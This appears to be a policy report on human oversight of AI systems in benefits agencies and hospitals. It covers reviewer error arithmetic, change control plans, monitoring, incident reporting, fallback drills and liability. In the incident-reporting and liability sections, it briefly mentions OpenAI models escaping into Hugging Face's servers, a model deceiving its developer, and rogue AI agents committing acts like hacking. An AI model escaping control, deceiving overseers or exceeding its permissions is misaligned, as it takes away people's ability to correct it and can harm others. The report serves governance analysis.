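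Citing sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on 16 skin disease questions each, first alone and then after they saw an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources didn't seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. There were few such cases, but the gap is large. An office that required citations as a safeguard could make its reviewers easier to mislead.

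People also ignore good advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Those without help got 49% right. The others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had set to be between 53% and 100% accurate. Caseworkers with the most accurate suggestions got 76% right, about 20 points below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right. A wrong suggestion on an easy question cut accuracy by two-thirds. The caseworkers lacked the main skill an overseer needs, which is reliably telling good suggestions from bad ones.

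The table compares accuracy in four tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the first two, and the third comes from *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment in which people could discuss each question with an AI model before answering again.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
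| Answering 72 questions after discussion | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Answering food benefit questions | 49% | 96–100% | 76% |

There is also good evidence that human oversight can work, mainly from settings where people know things that the system doesn't. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with 4,681 observations in an American child protection agency. Teams of social workers had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. For randomly chosen families, they could consult a risk score based on past welfare records. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation didn't rise. The workers didn't simply follow the score; they also knew what the caller had just reported and could discuss whether a visit would help. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams did better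 than the algorithm would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

Automation bias can also be rare in practice. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. In 477 readings, they reached the right diagnosis after getting it wrong without help, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The AI was wrong in only 120 readings, which left few chances for such harm, but the result is still much better than the mammography study would suggest.

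### When review adds errors

Suppose a benefits agency's system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 1% are wrong. Reviewers check every decision, catch 40% of the errors and wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions. They fix 40 errors but introduce 99 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 159. At three minutes per decision, the review also takes 500 staff hours a day, the work of about 67 full-time employees.

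Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Here e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct decisions that they overturn. With the agency's reviewers, e would have to be above about 2.4%. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 159 |
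| Reviewers catch 90% of errors | 100 | 109 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 0.1% of correct decisions | 100 | 70 |
| The system is wrong in 5% of cases | 500 | 395 |
| The system is wrong in 0.1% of cases | 10 | 106 |

Because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, even a reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would leave the agency slightly worse off by wrongly overriding correct decisions. Cutting wrongful overrides to 0.1% makes the review useful, but preventing each error then takes about 17 staff hours.

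The agency could reduce wrongful overrides by having a second officer confirm each one. Reviewers make 139 overrides a day, of which 40 are right. If the second officer approves 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, total errors fall to about 88 a day. At 15 minutes per override, this adds only 35 hours to the day's work. Reviewers might stop overriding decisions to avoid arguments with colleagues, and the agency would have to prevent that.

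Review can also be worthwhile when it increases the number of errors, if the errors it removes do more harm than the ones it adds. In the original example, the errors that reviewers correct would have to be about two and a half times as harmful as the ones they introduce. That could easily be true if reviewers check only refusals, since a wrongful refusal usually does far more harm than a wrongful approval.

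### Designs that use reviewers better

Reviewers can concentrate on the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose software flags 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on each flagged decision, catch 70% of the flagged errors and wrongly overturn 0.5% of the correct decisions that were flagged, the review takes 250 hours and reduces the total from 100 errors to about 63.

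Some evidence from medicine supports this. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that in a study of 227 radiologists, an AI model beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, yet access to its output didn't improve their average accuracy. They gave it too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. The danger is that no clinician would see the AI's confident mistakes. An agency should therefore flag cases for review by their features as well as by the system's confidence. For example, it could flag all claimants with irregular earnings. It should also review a random sample of the unflagged cases.

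Planting known errors among the decisions shows whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security has done this for years by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The benefits agency could insert 100 wrong decisions a day, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and remove them before they affect anyone. After ten days it would know the overall catch rate to within about three percentage points. It would also need to include unusual but correct decisions, or reviewers could score well by overturning everything that looked odd.

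Seeding errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Because seeding makes errors more common, a seeded test can overstate how well reviewers find rare errors. The results also depend on which errors are seeded, since somebody who catches every misspelled name may still miss a miscalculated income.

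A second AI system can check every decision, and people can settle the disagreements. Suppose the two systems make yes-or-no decisions with 100 errors each a day, and 50 of those errors are the same. They disagree in 100 cases, which take 25 staff hours to review at 15 minutes each. If people resolve 80% of these cases correctly, 70 errors remain, including the 50 shared ones. If the systems' errors were independent, they would share only about one error a day, and about 41 errors would remain after review. The second system should therefore come from another company and, if possible, use different information.

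*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of a similar approach by the team behind the Pakistani trial. Seventy-two doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks and saw a red, amber or green signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effect of the signal from that of the benchmark figure, and a wrong green signal could make doctors more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

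When people see the AI's answer also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking them to decide first reduces over-reliance. However, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up correct answers. A review of 52 health care studies, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than passing cases between the person and the AI. Deciding first also takes longer because the reviewer has to work through the whole file.

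| Design | Errors left per day | Staff hours per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | Nobody is watching for new faults |
| Review of every decision | 159 | 500 | Wrongful overrides outnumber corrections |
| Review of every decision, with overrides confirmed | 88 | 535 | Reviewers may stop objecting |
| Review of flagged decisions | 63 | 250 | Confident errors escape |
| Second system, with half of its errors shared | 70 | 25 | Shared errors escape |

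None of these designs can cope with a sudden fault that affects thousands of people. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 10%, reviewers who checked every decision and caught 40% of the errors would still let 600 wrong decisions through each day. But they could raise the alarm, because a reviewer who normally corrects an error every day or two would start correcting about six a day. An agency that collected overrides centrally would see the same jump across its staff.

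Somebody then needs the power to stop the whole service. Article 26 already requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but it doesn't specify who decides or how quickly. The agency should name an official on every shift who can stop the system without a manager's consent, and protect that official from punishment for false alarms made in good faith. It also needs a plan for handling cases while the system is stopped. If a decision takes half an hour by hand, a day's caseload needs 5,000 staff hours, ten times what the reviewers have. The agency could continue existing payments, decide urgent claims first and postpone refusals until the system is working again.

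### Whether a person must check every decision

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether doctors with AI outperform doctors without it. That comparison is enough if a doctor will make the decision anyway. A regulator considering whether to let the system decide also needs to know how the AI performs alone, because doctors with AI can easily outperform doctors without it and still do worse than the AI.

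There are stronger reasons to keep people involved. They may know facts that aren't in the file, as the child protection workers did, and they make different mistakes from AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either alone because their errors partly cancelled out. But the study combined separate opinions, and a hurried official who reads the AI's recommendation and clicks "approve" doesn't add one.

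That official's job becomes harder as the system improves. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks 150 a day will see about one real error every seven working days, and most apparent errors will be the reviewer's own misunderstandings. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The check can then become a formality that mainly reassures the public. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined an official register entry for Avola, a tool that supports welfare decisions, and called the promise that caseworkers have the final say a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

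A legislature shouldn't require a person to check every decision unless the check improves decisions or the law reserves the decision for a person. Before approval, the authority could have the applicant compare people alone, the system alone, and people with the system on the same cases, allowing only the time per case that staff will have in practice. If reviewers reduce harmful errors, the permit should require them and specify that time. If they don't, their time is better used on flagged cases, disagreements and complaints. Article 14 seems to allow this, because it requires that people be able to override any output but doesn't require them to examine each one.

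Judges should decide sentences even if the comparison favours the machine, but they need enough time to read the file properly. For decisions that the law does not reserve for people, the authority should repeat the comparison after each major update to the system, since reviewers who improved the old version's decisions may make the new version's worse.

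## Supervising a system after it is authorised

An approval covers the system that the authority examined, and that system soon changes. Suppose the FDA permits a hospital tool that sets doses of warfarin. Two months later, the software company moves the tool to a newer version of the general model behind it. The hospital instructs the tool to keep its answers short and connects it to a second laboratory. The hospital also takes over a group of care homes, which raises the average age of its patients by ten years. Nobody decided to replace the tool, but doctors are now using an untested system on patients whom the original trial barely included.

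A law can require the software company to report a new model version. But the hospital may not realise that its own changes matter, and there is nobody to report a change in the patients. American quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when they change its design, but Lenz notes that the performance of generative AI can drift without any distinct change. A supervisor therefore needs measurements of performance as well as rules about updates.

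### The FDA's change control plan

A change control plan is an agreement made in advance on which updates a provider may make without new approval. The best-developed version is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is non-binding guidance. The agency reissued it in August 2025, and the 2025 version recommends the same three documents. The process works as follows:

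1. The manufacturer describes a small number of specific changes it expects to make. It states how often it will make them, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how it will update the product and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
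4. The FDA reviews these documents along with the device and authorises both.
5. The manufacturer makes a change and compares the result with both the original device and the latest version. If the change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the change.
6. If the change passes, the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling and monitors the results. The plan may also include criteria for returning to an earlier version.

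Comparing each update with the original device prevents performance from declining gradually. If every update could be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule.

A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new application.

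Plans of this kind already work for narrow products. For example, Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, and its developer updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the developer checked that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

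### Whether a plan can cover a general model

Nobody has yet shown that a plan can cover a general model in medicine. When a laboratory replaces its model, the change is hard to describe because every ability may shift at once and the company that makes the warfarin tool may not know what the laboratory did. The company also can't assess each change separately, because one round of training produced them all.

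The company can still run the original test cases on the new model with the same pass marks, but those cases cover only what somebody thought to test. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that an outside model can also affect when a product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If the new model writes "5.0 mg" instead of "5 mg" and the hospital's software drops the decimal point, the patient gets ten times the right dose even though the model's answer was correct.

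An update can also introduce new dangers without changing the error rate. Suppose the old and new models each get 100 of 10,000 test doses wrong, but not the same 100. Some patients who used to get correct doses would now get wrong ones, while pharmacists would still be watching for the old mistakes. A plan should therefore limit the number of newly wrong answers as well as the total number of wrong answers.

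*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* rightly states that a change control plan does not give blanket permission for new intended uses or "unrestricted model replacement". For the warfarin tool, a plan could cover new laboratory formats, clearer instructions or an updated drug list. A successor model should need renewed approval. A system that answers any medical question can't have a useful plan, because nobody can list the tasks to test it on.

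As with a first approval, delaying a better model does harm. The authority should therefore aim to renew an approval in weeks, which is realistic because the test cases, reviewers and safety case already exist. The FDA has not decided how strict to be. Its August discussion paper considers options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before release, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

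European law has a similar but less detailed mechanism. Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in its original technical file. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't specify how precise that definition must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that such plans help only with changes that a company can foresee when it applies. The cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, even as its accuracy declines.

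### Fixed versions and renewed approval

The simplest way to keep an approval valid is to continue using the approved version of the model. The laboratory would make that version available for an agreed period and give notice before retiring it. The hospital could check for unannounced changes by sending the tool the same 200 questions every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Some variation is normal, but a sudden shift would suggest that somebody had changed the tool.

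A fixed model also ages. It won't know about a drug interaction that researchers discover next year, and attackers will have longer to find its weaknesses. The authority could let a supplier install an urgent security fix immediately, provided that it reports the fix within a day and repeats the original tests within a week. Other events need different responses:

| Event | What it should trigger |
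|---|---|
| A spelling correction on a screen | A record of the change |
| New instructions, settings or connected tools | The original tests again, with the results sent to the authority |
| A successor model | Renewed approval, using the original tests and recent live cases |
| A new task or group of patients | Separate approval for that task or group |
| An alarm from monitoring | An investigation within days, and a smaller caseload until it ends |
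| Two years with no other trigger | Renewed approval on recent cases |

The fixed two-year limit is for gradual changes that no single event reveals. Having a limit matters more than its exact length, and an authority could shorten it for systems whose users or inputs change quickly.

### How much monitoring is enough

Permits often specify the share of decisions that people must review, as Utah's do for monthly samples of AI prescriptions. The value of this review depends on how many errors the sample is likely to contain, which the percentage alone doesn't determine.

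Suppose a hospital group makes 100,000 dosing decisions a month, and experts review a random 5%. If the error rate rises from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of errors in the sample rises from 25 to 50. Counts of rare errors vary by chance, typically by roughly their square root, so a month at the lower rate would usually produce between 20 and 30. An alarm set at 40 errors would go off falsely about once in 24 years. At the higher rate, it would go off in more than nine months out of ten.

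A hospital that makes 2,000 decisions a month and reviews the same 5% would check only 100 of them. On average, it would find 0.5 errors a month before the error rate rose and one afterwards. At the higher rate, 37% of its monthly samples would contain no errors. If the hospital combined its results across months, it would need about 1,800 reviewed decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Reviewing that many would take 18 months, during which the higher rate would cause about 180 extra errors.

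| Decisions a month | Share reviewed | Expected errors found, before and after | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 25, then 50 | Usually within a month |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.5, then 1 | About 18 months |
| 2,000 | All | 10, then 20 | Usually one or two months |
| 2,000 at each of 50 hospitals, combined | 5% | 25, then 50 | Usually within a month, if all of them have the fault |

A reasonable rule is to review enough decisions to expect about 20 errors in a normal month. That means 4,000 reviews at an error rate of 0.5%, and 20,000 at 0.1%. Small hospitals can reach these numbers only by combining their results, which the authority or the provider would have to organise. Each hospital should still check its own figures, because a fault in one laboratory connection could go unnoticed in the national total. A small sample is enough to reveal a severe local fault, since if one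 hospital's error rate jumped to 10%, its 100 reviews would find about ten errors in the first month.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 40%, the sample of 5,000 will show 10 errors and then 20, an increase that is much harder to tell from chance. For loans, reviewers may not know the right answer for years.

Software can warn earlier, without expert grading, by checking whether the inputs have changed. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on patient records from two hospitals, comparing 34 features of each new batch of patients with those from the first hospital. With batches of 25, the method told the hospitals apart fairly well (0.82 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1). With at least 500 patients, it detected the second hospital every time at the preset threshold and raised no false alarms.

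The method can't detect a change in what the correct answer is. If a new guideline halves the recommended dose for certain patients, their records will look the same as before, but the tool's old answer will be wrong. Comparing 34 clinical measurements is also much easier than comparing the free text that a general model reads. Input checks are a useful addition to expert review but can't replace it.

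### Who must report incidents

Monitoring in one hospital protects patients elsewhere only if the hospital or its supplier reports the problems it finds. Aviation has the strongest reporting rules, partly because they cover dangerous events in which nobody was hurt.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to a national authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
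| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Provider, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Developer, to the state's emergency services office | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control that causes injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A few |
| US aviation | Aircraft operator, to the accident investigation board | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately | Some, with a voluntary scheme for others |
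| EU aviation | Pilots, engineers, controllers and their employers, to the authority | Events that may pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours for the person, then 72 for the employer | Yes |

If the warfarin tool recommended ten times the right dose and a pharmacist noticed in time, the AI Act would not require a report, because nobody was harmed. SB 53 wouldn't either, because it covers only one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. American device law is stricter and requires manufacturers to report, normally within 30 days, any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

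Article 73 of the AI Act contains the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the recent delay as covering a different part of the Act, so the duty may already be legally in force. It probably has little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. In finance, only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, will require an extra report under the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

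The reporting duty for the most advanced models already applies, but companies and regulators disagree about its reach. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its models' escape into Hugging Face's servers, but that future incidents may fall outside the law.

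People also have to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. American pilots can report to a confidential scheme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine them or suspend their licence. The Commission has moved slightly in this direction. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes its statement that a report on an advanced model is not an admission of wrongdoing. A nurse who makes a mistake with an AI tool needs similar protection, or the hospital may never learn that the screen was confusing.

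Requiring a separate report for every near miss would overwhelm the authority. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 0.5% would generate 500 reports a month. Providers could have 72 hours to report any error that might have killed someone, and could send monthly totals for the rest.

Those totals matter because a gradual decline may never produce a reportable event. A review of 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's database, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, found the reporting system inadequate for judging the devices' safety, partly because declining accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event. European device law already requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in certain less serious incidents. An AI law could copy this and make a monitoring alarm reportable before anyone has found an injured patient.

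### Suspension and what replaces the system

Several organisations may need to stop a system. The hospital can act within minutes, but it sees only its own patients. A regulator can protect every hospital, but it needs evidence and legal authority. The FDA, for example, can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device, and to tell hospitals to stop using it, if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. The supplier can also switch off its model and may do so for commercial reasons, so the permit should require long notice of a commercial withdrawal, except in an emergency.

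Withdrawing a faulty update doesn't by itself restore service. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in less than 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A provider should therefore release each AI update to a few users first, and never to every hospital in a region on the same day.

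Returning to the previous version is usually the quickest remedy if an update caused the fault. It won't help if the patients or the laboratory reports have changed, because the old version will perform poorly on them too. Afdideh and colleagues' decision rules cover this situation. When they trained a replacement on deliberately corrupted data, it detected only 43% of sepsis cases. The model already in use also failed on the new data, so neither was safe. A hospital in that position needs to have staff do the work themselves or use a different system.

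A second AI system is useful only if it is ready to use. The authority would have to approve it beforehand, and the hospital could give it a tenth of the cases so that staff know how to use it. It should run on different servers and come from another laboratory, because two products with different names may depend on the same general model. Even unrelated models share some errors. A second supplier may be too expensive for a small hospital, but a group of hospitals could share one.

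People who work with an AI system may become worse at doing the same work without it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined the performance of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall, but it suggests that skills can decline within months, even when people use AI only for assistance.

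There may also be too few pharmacists left to take over if the tool is withdrawn. The hospital group with 100,000 decisions a month handles about 3,300 a day, which would take 37 pharmacists at five minutes each. If the group has kept ten, they can set 900 doses a day, just enough for the urgent cases if these are a quarter of the total. The other patients could stay on their last dose for a short time, but after five days about 12,000 of them would be waiting. Withdrawing a slightly faulty tool could then do more harm than leaving it on with tighter limits.

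### A fallback drill

A regulator could find out whether withdrawal is safe by requiring a drill before approval and twice a year afterwards. For the warfarin tool, the rules might be:

1. An inspector chooses the date and gives no warning. At least one drill a year takes place at night or on a weekend.
2. For 24 hours, staff lose access to the tool and to every other product that relies on the same laboratory. They work with the normal number of people on duty.
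3. The tool keeps running where staff can't see it. A separate safety team compares its doses with theirs and steps in if a patient is in danger.
4. Staff must set the first dose within 30 minutes and 99% of urgent doses on time.
5. Independent experts grade 300 of the doses and allow no more than ten harmful errors.

The limit in the last rule assumes that pharmacists made harmful errors in 2% of cases before the hospital started using the tool. A team that still has that error rate would pass about 96% of the time. If its rate had risen to 5%, it would pass about 11% of the time. The inspector should also record the backlog after 24 hours and calculate how long the hospital could continue.

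A drill carries some risk for patients and takes staff away from other work. The safety team reduces the risk, and a planned day without the tool is much safer than an unplanned one. A mistake during a power grid drill could black out a city, so grid operators should practise on a simulator and take manual control of only a small, isolated part of the real network.

If the hospital fails a drill, the authority should stop it from giving the tool more work, order extra training or recruitment, and repeat the drill within a month. It shouldn't switch the tool off, because the drill has shown that staff can't cope without it. If the hospital fails again, the authority should reduce the tool's caseload gradually as people take over. The authority can also use drill results to limit growth. Before doubling its caseload, which would bring urgent doses to about 1,650 a day, the hospital group would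 have to show that its pharmacists could set that many without the tool.

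## Assigning liability and protecting the people affected

Even a well-supervised system will harm some people. Liability law helps an injured patient, who needs compensation, much more than it helps someone who has wrongly lost a benefit and mainly needs a quick way to get it back.

### One overdose and three defendants

Suppose an update makes the general model behind a hospital's warfarin tool write "5.0 mg" instead of "5 mg", and the hospital's record-keeping program drops the decimal point. A busy pharmacist approves 50 mg, and the patient has a brain haemorrhage. The patient can sue the model's developer, the tool's maker and the hospital, but each can blame the other two.

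| Defendant | What the patient must prove | Where the claim may break |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, as model provider | The model was defective and made the tool unsafe | The model chose the right dose |
| Software company, as system provider | The tool was defective and caused the overdose | The tool passed on the right dose, and the hospital's program changed it |
| Hospital, as deployer | Staff or managers were careless, and this caused the overdose | Relying on an approved tool may have been reasonable |

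A patient given ten times the correct dose on an AI tool's recommendation has a fairly strong claim against the hospital, because a pharmacist should notice the error. Her claim would be much weaker if the tool had recommended 7 mg instead of 5. The better the tool's record, the more reasonable it is for staff to trust it, so a patient harmed by a rare error may find that nobody at the hospital was careless. She would then depend on product liability, which requires her to prove a defect but not carelessness.

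### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier:

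1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
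3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In the warfarin case, the software company will argue that its tool wasn't defective because it had the right answer. But the court must consider how other products will foreseeably affect the tool, and a company that sells to hospitals can expect their software to read the tool's output. If the court finds a defect, the hospital's mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient. The company also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if an update within its control caused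 the defect.

The laboratory has a better defence, because the maker of a component isn't liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. That defence would be weaker if the laboratory's model had chosen the wrong dose. The patient may still have to sue the laboratory to see its records, since the Directive's disclosure duty applies only to defendants.

Liability is harder to assign when a system makes an error that its regulator has allowed for. If an authority permits harmful errors in 1% of doses and the tool stays within the limit, a court could decide that the tool was as safe as the public could expect. The Directive doesn't settle this. It makes compliance a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A legislature could avoid the dispute by making providers of approved systems pay for every serious injury their errors cause, with no need to prove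 a defect. If a tool made a million decisions a year and seriously injured 50 people, its provider would owe $10 million at $200,000 each, or $10 per decision. That is expensive, but the injured patients would otherwise bear the cost.

Companies can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. This defence could be valuable to AI companies, whose systems often fail in ways they didn't expect. But the preamble says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile this with the defence, which member states may remove for certain kinds of product.

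The Directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to pass their national laws. A tool already on sale stays under the old rules until somebody substantially modifies it, and replacing its general model might count as a substantial modification. Some countries will miss the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 4 December Austria had only a draft law and no government bill before parliament. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country puts it into national law, so Austrian patients may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

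### Harm that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It excludes discrimination and purely financial loss, so it does not help people wrongly refused a loan, a job or a benefit by a system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive's protection for people's safety with JPMorgan's decision to make customers bear any losses its AI agent causes.

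The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of these people. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could also, in some cases, have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act can't fill this gap because it lets regulators fine companies but doesn't compensate anyone.

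### American courts and bills

In the United States the patient would rely mainly on state law, and it is still unclear how far that law treats AI as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a verdict. Shortly before the settlement, Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet decided whether a chatbot's developer was liable.

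Strict prior approval can limit patients' ability to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a device in the highest-risk class blocks most state claims about its safety. Makers of moderate-risk devices generally don't get this protection. A law that requires prior approval for AI systems should therefore state that patients can still sue, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic does.

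The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. However, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between developers and users. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

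Several bills try to fill these gaps, but most would do little for the warfarin patient:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products. She could sue the developer for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.
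- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal as well as civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It wouldn't cover a wrong dose.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue over harm by AI agents, so it may not help a hospital's own patient.
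- A draft from Senate negotiators would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Patients could lose more than they gained if the override reached ordinary injury claims.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A useful bill would make the companies jointly liable, so that the patient can collect full damages from one of them and the companies then divide the cost. The Institute for Law & AI recommends this, along with some limits on contracts that let powerful developers pass their liability to others. The EU's Directive already makes companies jointly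 liable and prevents them from limiting a victim's claim by contract, though they can still divide the cost among themselves.

### Why liability deters poorly when losses are very large

A company can't pay more than it owns. If p is the yearly probability of an accident, H is the harm and A is the company's assets, a company that cares only about its own money will pay for a safeguard that prevents the accident only if:

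yearly cost of the safeguard < p × (the smaller of H and A)

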